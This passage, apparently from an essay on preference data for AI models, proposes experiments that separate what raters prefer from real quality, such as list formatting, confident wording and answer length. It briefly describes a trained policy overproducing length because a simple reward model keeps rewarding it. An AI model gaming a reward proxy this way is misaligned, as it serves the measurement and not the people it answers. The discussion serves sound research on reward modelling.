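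Even an edit that changes only one feature shows only which version people prefer, so researchers must also measure how the feature affects readers to decide whether it is part of quality. They could give readers the same facts as either a list or a paragraph and test how quickly and accurately they find one. For confident wording, they could measure how often readers accept a wrong answer. A preference for lists is justified if lists help people find facts, but confident wording that only makes errors more believable isn't part of quality, even if raters in every country like it.

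People may prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word one without wanting 900 words, but a simple reward model trained on that comparison could keep rewarding extra length. Testing edited answers at several lengths would show where the preference stops or reverses. If it stops at 400 words and the trained policy writes 900, the developer can shorten its answers without going against raters' preferences.
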